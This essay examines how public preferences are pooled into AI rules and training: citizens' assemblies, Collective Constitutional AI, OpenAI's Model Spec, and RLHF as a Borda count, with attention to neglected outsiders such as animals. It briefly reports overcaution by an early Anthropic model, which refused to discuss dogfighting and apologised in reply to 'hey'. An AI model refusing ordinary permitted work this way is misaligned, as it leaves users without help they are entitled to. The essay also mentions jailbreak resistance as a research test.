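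The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Both changes favour people who tend to rank low in surveys of moral concern, and would-be asylum seekers had no part in the assembly. But views on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free childcare from birth rose slightly. Because every group used the machine, it is unclear how much of the change came from the mediation and how much from thinking about the questions. A person might also support reducing the prison population to save money rather than out of concern for prisoners.

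### Scaling up, and what might get lost

The machine's designers could amplify minority views by changing the rule that combines the predicted rankings, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Researchers tried several rules in an earlier version of the system, from one that weighed everyone equally to one that counted only the view of the person who liked a statement least. Like a veto, the latter rule would help a lone defender of hens and a lone objector equally.

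They also warn that in very large groups, a system designed for the widest approval may produce short, bland statements. One remedy they suggest is to work in stages. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine could draft a statement of common ground for each table, then combine those statements ten at a time.

Working in stages could create a new problem for outsiders, because the seating plan could matter as much as the voting rule. Suppose 100 of the thousand people care about farmed fish. If they are spread evenly, one to a table, each may fail to get fish into the table's statement. Fish could then be missing from every statement before the second stage begins, although a tenth of the participants care about them. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, all ten statements would mention fish.

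Tessler and colleagues note that the second model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, which would give those people less influence even if the election counted every ranking equally.

Other researchers doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critiques from 2025. Volpe argued that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that the mediator's design builds in an idea of what deliberation is for, so it is not neutral. The designers of the Habermas Machine reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement without hiding it, and that people may endorse the statement because they found the process fair.

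An alternative is to publish several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents people's opinions in proportion to their numbers. With ten statements for a thousand people, the 100 who care about fish could expect one statement to represent their view. This would put their view on record, but someone would still have to decide what to do about the fish.

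*Habermolt* addresses a different limit, the need for people to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That could let far more people take part, but it removes what a deliberative poll measures, which is how people's own views change. If a representative changes its position because of a good argument about fish, the person it represents may never have heard the argument, and may not agree.

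## Rules for AI models written with the public

In July 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that wants more people to have a say over AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that won, whereas nobody had to act on the statements that groups produced with the Habermas Machine.

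*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The winning rules formed a constitution, a written list of principles used to train or guide a model's behaviour. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, already had one, which employees had put together from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so the experiment compares the public's pooled values with those a developer would have chosen alone.

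### From 1,127 proposals to 75 principles

The process had seven steps:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. All of them had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in earlier trials without this screening often submitted confused or off-topic rules.
2. The participants voted on short statements on an online platform called Polis, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure". The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples. After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own.
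3. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates and anything hateful, irrelevant or nonsensical, which left 275.
4. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. One was nearly twice the size of the other.
5. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as they had counted in Anthropic's constitution.
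6. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, most of which began "Choose the response that". This gave 75 principles.
7. During training, a second model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. The chatbot learned to give answers like the ones it picked.

Anthropic's constitution had some influence on the public one. Seven of the 21 seed statements came from Anthropic's, and five of those passed, including one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference because participants added so many other statements. That may be true of the list as a whole, but participants might not have thought of all five themselves.

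### What it took to pass

Because group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, a statement can fail even if most people support it. Suppose two-thirds of participants are in one group, where 95% agree with a statement, and the rest are in a second group, where only 40% agree. About 77% of all participants then agree, so the statement would win a majority vote. But its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, which is below the effective cut-off of 0.723 for the public constitution.

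With two groups, a statement needs just over 85% agreement in each to reach that cut-off, or 72% in one if everyone in the other agrees. This requirement is fairly close to unanimity. It protects a small group of participants from a larger one, but offers no comparable protection to people outside both groups.

The 85% figure came from the decision to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not from a judgment about how much agreement is enough. If that constitution had contained fewer ideas, it would have been harder for the public's statements to pass. The number of opinion groups also affects which statements pass. A statement with 88% support in every group scores 0.77 and passes if there are two groups, but scores 0.68 and fails if there are three.

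"Unsure" votes also lower a statement's score as much as disagreement does. This could make it harder to protect beings that people know little about. Someone who has never wondered whether fish feel pain would probably vote "unsure" on a statement about protecting them, which would lower its score.

Huang and colleagues note that they could have kept all the statements and used the higher-scoring ones more often in training. That would have worked more like a weighted sum, because a statement scoring 0.3 would have had some influence on the model instead of none.

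### Equality passed, priority failed

One of the seed statements was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. In the published voting data, 512 people agreed with it, 247 disagreed and 167 were unsure. Most people in both groups agreed (53% and 59%), but multiplying those shares gives a score of only 0.31, which was too low for the statement to get into the constitution.

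The same happened to two opposing statements. One would have put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. They scored 0.35 and 0.33. Huang and colleagues correctly describe them as conflicting statements that lacked consensus across the groups, but most people in both groups agreed with each of them. A majority vote would have adopted both, and the model would have had to resolve conflicts between them.

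Participants were much more willing to support equality. A statement that the AI should act on values of universal human equality scored 0.79. This may be because "prioritise" implies that someone else comes second, whereas treating everyone equally sounds as if nobody loses anything. Voters in the referendums on animals also seemed more willing to support protections when they did not expect to bear much of the cost.

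Three statements about disabled people, which the researchers merged into one principle, scored even higher, between 0.83 and 0.87. The same participant wrote two of the three. Anthropic's constitution contained nothing specific about disability, and nearly everyone who voted on the idea accepted it. This fits the hopeful view of pooling, in which one person notices something that others have missed.

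The public constitution leaves out respect for non-Western perspectives, even though only 8% of those who voted on this principle were against it. The seed statement came from Anthropic's constitution, and 179 people agreed with it, 17 disagreed and 18 were unsure. Its score was 0.69, just below the cut-off, and it would probably have passed if the researchers had ignored the "unsure" votes.

### Whom the two constitutions name

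Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes the full lists of the public's principles and the company's. About half the ideas in the two lists overlap. Compared with the company's principles, the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on what a model should do, and less on what it should avoid. The lists also differ in which beings they mention.

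| | Public constitution (75 principles) | Anthropic's constitution (58 principles) |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | One principle on understanding and accessibility | Not named |
| Grounds for equal treatment | Race, sex, age, religion, sexual orientation, economic background | Race, sex, language, religion, opinion, national or social origin, property, birth |
| People outside the West | Not named | Three principles on non-Western people and cultures, and one on less rich or industrialised countries |
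| Children | Not named | One principle on suitability for children |
| Humanity as a whole | Avoid threatening or eradicating it | Avoid threatening it, including in the long run |
| Animals | Not named | Not named |
| AI systems | Should be tools and show no jealousy of humans | Should show little concern for their own benefit |

Compared with Anthropic's list, the public constitution adds a group with members among the American public but omits one whose members are mostly outside it. It is therefore wider in one respect but narrower in its concern for outsiders. This is only one comparison, and the non-Western statement narrowly missed inclusion, so the result does not show that the public cares less about foreigners than Anthropic's employees do.

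Both lists protect future people only indirectly, through the principles about threats to humanity. The principles about AI systems mainly concern how a model presents itself, so they don't settle whether its interests matter. But participants showed little enthusiasm for AI systems having an inner life, and a statement that AI should have emotion scored 0.14.

None of the 21 seed statements mentioned animals, and a participant's suggestion to protect them would have needed strong support in both opinion groups to succeed. About 63% of California voters supported the 2018 ban on eggs from caged hens, but a similar statement with that much support in both groups would have scored only 0.40. A statement supporting legal rights for sentient AI, which 38% of Americans favored, would have scored 0.14 on the same basis.

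A model may still consider a group that its constitution leaves out. Where no principle applies, the model relies on the rest of its training, which the public did not choose and which was the same for both models here.

A constitution of this kind also barely specifies how much each group counts. Huang and colleagues weighted every principle equally, although participants probably cared about some more than others. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Disabled people gained coverage, but participants did not vote on how much weight disabled people's needs should have against, say, the principle that answers should be convenient.

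### Less biased, but not necessarily more caring

The researchers tested both models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. For example, a model might read about an old man and a young man using their phones, then have to say which one is struggling. Nothing in the passage indicates which, so the unbiased answer is that there is not enough information.

The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested, with the largest improvements for disability and physical appearance. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the experiment, describes the difference in bias as clear but small. It was the only clear difference the company found in its standard evaluations.

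A model can show low bias without having wide moral concern. A model that gave no weight to anyone's interests could get a perfect score by always answering that there is not enough information, and the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity may have encouraged that kind of answer. The test also compares groups of humans with one another, so a model could do well on it and still treat hens as if they didn't matter.

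One example the researchers chose to show how the models differ is a question about whether to ban dogfights to the death. The model trained on the public constitution answered yes and added that "All dogs deserve to live freely without fear of violence." The model trained on Anthropic's constitution apologised and declined to give advice about dogfighting or animal cruelty.

The models' willingness to state an opinion explains the difference in their answers better than a difference in concern for dogs. The company's model often refused to discuss such subjects. It also declined to say whether the moon landing was faked and refused to engage with a question about legalising murder, which doesn't suggest that it cared less about human victims. Both constitutions oppose cruelty, and the public's version of that principle began as one of Anthropic's seed statements.

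Dogfighting is also an easy case because most people already oppose it. A question about battery cages or the slaughter of fish would have better tested whether the public's rules widened the model's concern.

On questions from American opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the company's model's answers. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model refused more often to give an opinion on political questions. People who ask an AI to be impartial may get one that doesn't share their opinions, including any they hold about animals or foreigners.

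### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

A principle affects a model only if some of the training questions are relevant to it. Anthropic used the same set of practice questions for both models and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those questions. A principle about disabled people, for example, would have little effect if few of the questions involved disability.

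The company also had to decide how much weight to give harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Its first models were so cautious about harm that one replied to "hey" by apologising for its earlier harmful answers. The researchers fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data. They found that this weighting mattered much more than they had expected, but the participants had not voted on it.

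The wording of a principle may matter too. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *C3AI* that principles about what a model should do matched people's preferences better than principles about what it should avoid. But after training, models were better at following the principles about what to avoid. If the same was true in the Anthropic experiment, the ban on endorsing cruelty would have changed the model's behaviour more than the instruction to be understanding of disabled people.

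Kyrychenko and colleagues also cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15, and the resulting model still did well on tests of safety, reasoning and mathematics. This suggests that many principles in a long constitution are redundant for those purposes, but they may not be redundant for every group. If one of the 43 deleted principles had been the only one about people in poorer countries, a general safety test might not have detected the loss.

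### OpenAI's search for shared preferences

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started from its existing Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the rules in this document with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.

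Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec, but an AI model then ranked the same answers according to it. On average, people agreed with this model about 80% of the time.

The 80% average agreement is hard to judge. If the figure refers to pairs of answers, as seems likely, random guessing would produce 50%. The model that applied the Spec had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training. The average could also mean that everyone disagreed with the Spec on a fifth of the questions, or that a fifth of the people disagreed with it on nearly all of them.

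Participants largely agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and turned them into proposed changes to the Spec. In one version, an AI model wrote the proposals and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to people's rankings. In another, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals.

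OpenAI adopted some of the changes, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Its reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when they compared individual answers. For example, permissive rules might allow someone to manipulate many people with targeted political messages. OpenAI also notes that participants could judge erotica without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

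In such cases, the people at risk may not be part of the conversation that a participant is judging. A company that overrules the public to protect those people can show wider concern than the pooled preferences reflect. But the company also has commercial and legal interests, and the public has to trust its explanation for rejecting a proposal.

Because the exercise focused on shared preferences, it was unlikely to pick up a concern held only by a minority. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements can reveal cultural divides that no single rule will resolve, and it left the disagreements for future research. The company also chose the prompts, so participants could comment only on the subjects it raised.

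### Other ways of asking

The Collective Intelligence Project later let smaller communities write constitutions for their own chatbots, again using group-aware consensus. Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes three of them:

- Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, using local examples.
- Nigerian social media influencers wanted one that respected the country's cultures and religions and suggested local solutions before foreign ones.
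- People returning to society after long prison sentences wanted one that would always suggest talking to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer.

The last rule came from experience. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what their clients tell them, so ordinary advice to seek help may put a former prisoner at risk. In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, someone proposed restricting AI for people with criminal records, and the organisers removed the statement. People who are outsiders in one process can get useful protection by taking part in another, which hens and future people can't do.

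All three communities finished their constitutions, but members made little use of the resulting chatbots. People can usually change how a personal chatbot behaves by telling it what they want. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that collective rules are more useful for systems that people can't control individually, such as an AI that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first. Outsiders also have the most at stake in these systems, since one person's instructions can't change how the system treats everyone else.

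It also found that people agree easily on abstract ideas such as fairness but find it harder to say what an AI should do. This is a reason to be cautious about the high consensus in the Anthropic experiment. Almost everyone can accept that an AI should oppose cruelty but still disagree about whether a battery cage is cruel.

Discussion might have exposed such disagreements, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants voted on one another's statements without deliberating. 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should interact with humans in a forum organised for Meta, the owner of Facebook. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the participants' views before and after the discussions.

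*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes a more recent method, which draws principles from people's stated reasons for preferring one answer to another and from their general statements about values. To choose among the general statements, the method represents each as a point in a space where similar ideas lie close together, then favours those nearest the centre, using closeness to the centre as a rough substitute for consensus. This could work against outsiders. If 50 people write about honesty and one writes about fish, the statement about fish will probably lie far from the centre, even if the other 50 would have agreed with it. In the Anthropic experiment, people could at least vote for an idea that only one participant had thought of.

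### The rules that developers use now

OpenAI's rules combine a few limits that nobody can override with many defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that its models should follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's instructions take priority over those from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions take priority over users'. The company says benefiting humanity is its own goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal independently. If the models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions on a very large scale.

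This approach accommodates different values by letting people choose for themselves. That works well for tone or style, but outsiders must depend on the fixed limits and the user's goodwill. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help without first demanding an ethical justification. By the same reasoning, it should presumably help someone plan a battery-cage egg farm without insisting on discussing the hens' welfare.

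In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

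"Those affected" could include people who never use the model, and perhaps animals. But the reference to norms may limit how much this helps animals, since egg industry norms permit a great deal that harms hens. The approach is also based on faithfulness to human intent, which includes hens' interests only through humans who care about them.

The reorganisation may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and effect. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Conflicts between what a user wants and what is good for an outsider are often hard cases.

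Anthropic has replaced its list of 58 principles with *Claude's constitution*, a much longer document that explains its reasoning and applies to the company's main, generally available models. It encourages Claude to act in ways that people with many different worldviews could reasonably accept. It also lists the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among the many things Claude should weigh. In this respect, a document written mainly by a developer covers more than the one the public wrote in 2023. However, the list does not establish how much weight those interests get or whether they would prevail over a user's wishes.

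The public has influenced these documents, but mostly in small ways. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights as a result of the public experiment. An idea from a few participants therefore reached a widely used product. The current constitution credits many contributors at Anthropic "and beyond", but this doesn't mean that a representative sample of the public voted on it.

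At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. The company says many changes have come from public feedback, including its efforts to gather democratic input, but it decides which suggestions to accept. The public may not be happy with that arrangement. In a later survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

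## Training AI models on many people's preferences

Developers can bring people's values into a chatbot through written principles, but they also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Nobody proposes or votes on rules in this second method, but the training still has to turn conflicting choices into one way of behaving.

### One score for everyone

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

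1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. Training adjusts the scores until the gaps between them predict people's choices as well as possible.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

The second step usually assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a score 0.85 higher for A gives about 70%.

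Suppose someone asks for an omelette recipe, and 70% of raters prefer a plain recipe to one that also suggests eggs from better-kept hens. Training sets the plain recipe's score 0.85 above the other's. It would set the same gap if every rater were torn and picked the plain recipe 70% of the time, so you can't tell from the scores whether a minority firmly disagrees or everyone is undecided.

The third step can make the minority's answer almost disappear. If the two recipes were equally likely before training, a penalty with a strength of 1 would lead the chatbot to give the plain recipe 70% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. At a strength of 0.1, it would give the plain recipe 99.98% of the time. The developer sets the penalty's strength without input from the raters.

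Researchers rarely discuss whether such choices express people's values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of those papers left values undefined and used preferences as a stand-in.

### The hidden Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. They proved that, with hidden context and unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, this procedure follows a voting rule called Borda count. The reward model ranks each answer by the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

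Their example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. In a version with invented numbers, eight students are rich and two are poor.

| Answer | Value to each rich student | Value to each poor student | Average value | Borda count |
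|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 50 | 10.8 | 20% |

Essay tips beat campus visits for all ten students and beat the Pell Grant for eight, an average win rate of 90%. The Pell Grant answer beats each alternative for only two students, so it comes last, although it has by far the highest average value. If it were worth 4 to each poor student instead of 50, everyone would make the same choices, so the scores would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average values from anonymous comparisons like these.

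Compared with adding up values, preference training tends to neglect outsiders whom a few raters care about intensely. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this has a benefit, because a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda count also differs from a majority vote in that it depends on which other answers are available. Suppose five raters judge three replies to the omelette question: the plain recipe, the recipe with a suggestion about hens, and a long lecture on egg farming. Three raters rank them in that order, and the other two rank the recipe with the suggestion first, the lecture second, and the plain recipe last.

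- The suggestion beats the plain recipe for two raters and the lecture for all five, so its Borda count is 70%.
- The plain recipe beats each alternative for three raters, so its count is 60%.

Without the lecture, the plain recipe would win by three to two. Adding an answer that nobody likes best has changed the winner, this time in the hens' favour. The majority could reverse that result by pretending to prefer the lecture to the suggestion, which would cut the suggestion's count to 40%.

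*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) finds the same behaviour in direct preference optimisation, a popular method that works without a separate reward model. In one example, raising one answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two answers wins, even with unlimited data.

They also applied the Borda count to a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. It put "not too likely" first, although that was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. An estimate of average satisfaction put "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each option appeared changed the Borda winner.

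### How much satisfaction gets lost

If people choose more consistently when they care more, their choices show something about how strongly they feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far this helps. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what a training method achieves in the worst case. It depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 10, someone who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 picks the first about 88% of the time.

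With one comparison from each person, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. At β = 10, a method might achieve only a fifth of the best possible average. Standard preference training can do far worse when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper limit.

An alternative called Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Its guarantee for raters is better, close to the minimum of β/2, but covers only their average satisfaction. In the omelette example, the plain recipe beats both alternatives by three to two, so Nash learning would always choose it and drop the suggestion about hens, unless the penalty for changing the model prevented this.

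### Answers nobody offered

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. If 1% of a chatbot's recipes mention hens, about 2% of random pairs will contain one recipe that mentions them and one that doesn't. In the other 98%, a rater who cares about hens can't show it. The Moral Machine had a similar problem, since its users couldn't choose to ignore a person's sex.

PRISM, a dataset from 2024, used a more diverse group of raters and lets researchers link each rating to the rater's background. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models on subjects they chose and rated the answers. Researchers can therefore see where groups disagree, but they can't see whether people would have preferred an answer that none of the models gave.

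*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that candidate answers drawn from several models were still too similar to learn people's preferences from, even on two of the main dimensions along which values differ around the world.

The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, therefore uses negatively correlated sampling, in which including one answer makes similar ones less likely to appear. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, so researchers can compare different voting rules on the same question. PRISM is less suited to this because its participants wrote their own prompts.

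How much concern a model learns for outsiders may depend as much on the variety of answers raters choose between as on the variety of raters. If a thousand vegans chose between two beef recipes, a model trained on their choices would learn nothing about their concern for cows.

### Raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed replacing the single score with one for each group of raters. The developer does not need to know the groups in advance:

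1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrain each model on its own raters. Repeat until the groups settle.
3. Find the group that is least satisfied with the chatbot's current answers, and train the chatbot to satisfy that group better. Repeat, since the worst-off group may change.

In one set of experiments with two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for that majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

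They then compared trained chatbots with the starting model. On the same pair of groups, a chatbot trained with a single score on the ten-to-one data won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With the new method, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. But GPT-4 both stood in for the raters and judged the results, so the experiment does not show how well the method would find groups among real people. These models are also several generations old. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method can make training unstable and takes a lot of computing power because it needs several reward models.

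Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection: comparisons reveal only the gaps between one group's scores, not how satisfied that group is compared with another. Consider these invented scores:

| Reply | Raters who care about hens | Other raters | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Recipe with a suggestion about hens | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The method would choose the suggestion. Adding 10 to both scores in the first column would leave every predicted choice the same, but the lower scores would become 3 and 2, and the plain recipe would win. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, weighted sums are the only rules that avoid this problem, among those that combine the groups' scores for each answer separately. A developer could measure each group's gain over the original chatbot's answers, which would cancel the added 10. The result would then depend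 on those answers, just as the result of bargaining depends on the default.

Even when the method works, it protects the least satisfied group of raters, so hens benefit only if that group cares about them.

### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a range of scores. In one version of their method, the reward model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every answer. The probability that people prefer A to B is then Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's input.

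They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without labeling for the reward model which was which. The method detected the conflict, since the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined them.

The new method also helped resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Another version of the new method, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, reduced this to 13% and was almost as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers.

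Judging answers by their worst scores is similar to giving critics a veto. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has a bottom-1% score of about −3.7. A duller answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores about 0.03, so it would be preferred. This method could stop a chatbot from helping someone arrange a dogfight, but it could also stop the chatbot from mentioning hens if that annoys some people.

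Developers could learn more by collecting different data. Shirali and colleagues show that linking just two comparisons by the same rater allows a partial correction. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that raters need to compare three answers rather than two. In the omelette example, a full ranking shows that the two raters who want the suggestion prefer even a lecture to a plain recipe.

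### Choosing several statements

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) avoids combining everyone's views into one answer. It uses a language model to predict how well a statement represents a particular person, and to write new statements that a given number of people will like. A statement that has to please everyone in the group ends up as a lowest common denominator, but if it has to please only one person, the others may dislike it.

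To choose five statements for 100 people, the process first looks for a statement that 20 of them would strongly support. It assigns that statement to its 20 strongest supporters, then repeats the search among the remaining 80 people. Suppose a single available statement would have received at least a certain rating from every member of a group of 20. If the language model performs both tasks perfectly, at least one member of that group is guaranteed a statement they rate at least that highly. Twenty people who care about hens could therefore get a statement, but the guarantee doesn't cover a group of 19.

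Fish and colleagues tried this with Americans' views on abortion. They wrote five statements from one sample's opinions and matched each person in a second sample of 100 to one of the statements. Of these people, 84 said their statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Each statement had to express a whole viewpoint, because the researchers expected statements about separate aspects to be vague and inoffensive.

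The original guarantee assumed a perfect language model, which doesn't exist. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a version that weakens gradually as the model makes more errors. Their system limits the total number of words and divides them among views in proportion to support. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, statements of the first view get 90% of the words. The system did better than four alternatives on drug reviews and a public discussion about improving a city.

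### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for models that serve people with different values. Asking a chatbot whether it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens can illustrate these aims.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers, including those that have suggestive evidence behind them or that a substantial part of the population accepts. The chatbot would explain several positions on cages.
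- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully adopting a view on request. The chatbot could answer as a vegan or as an egg farmer.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving answers as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of people think buying the eggs is wrong, the chatbot would say so 30% of the time.

The first aim is the most reliable way to get hens' interests covered, provided that whoever defines "reasonable" includes the case for them. The second lets the user decide whether to consider hens, and under the third, the attention hens get depends on how many people already care about them.

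Early evidence suggested that standard training made the third aim harder to achieve. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers and those of survey respondents before and after such training, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Distances rose in all but one of their comparisons. The training also taught the models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from pooling preferences.

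In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to match a population's answers. By October 2026, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* listed several, including methods that train directly on survey distributions. Further training therefore does not have to narrow a model's answers.

Newer tests also check whether variety is genuine. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), OvertonBench uses human judgments to measure how many viewpoints an answer covers, while PluralEval compares answers with the opinions in real crowd discussions. To produce varied answers, an earlier system combined the work of several models that each represented a community, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained one small model to present multiple perspectives by itself.

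These tests still leave gaps. Of the 29 papers that met the survey's strictest criteria, only four addressed Overton pluralism, and none of those examined a particular country or social group. A model can also match a population's overall views while seriously misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support a ban on cages. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still match the overall support of 50%.

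A model can also score well while dropping a minority view completely. If 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers, a model that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time would need to change only a tenth of its answers to match. But if that 10% were the only people who would give fish legal protection, the model would never express their view.

### Testing models' concern for animals

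AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark from 2025, asks language models questions about animals, and other language models judge whether the answers would increase or reduce harm to animals. Results varied by model and by kind of animal. SpeciesismBench, also from 2025, tests how models respond to statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. The models usually recognised such statements but rarely condemned them.

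Neither benchmark isolates the effect of pooling preferences. A finished model's answers reflect the text it learned from, its raters' choices, the developer's written principles and other training. A model could show little concern for animals because its raters care little about them, or because the rule for combining their preferences ignores the few who care a lot.

A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same comparisons, using a different aggregation rule for each, and then run both benchmarks. It would also have to measure the raters' own concern for animals, since a model could outscore the others and still show less concern than its typical rater. The experiments on worst-off groups and ranges of scores can't replace this one because they tested things like conciseness, tone and jailbreaks.

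### A floor beneath people's preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that AI should meet fixed standards whatever people prefer, so even a better method of pooling preferences would have the wrong aim. AI should instead aim for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. As long as it meets these standards, it could adapt to local customs and to legitimate disagreements about values.

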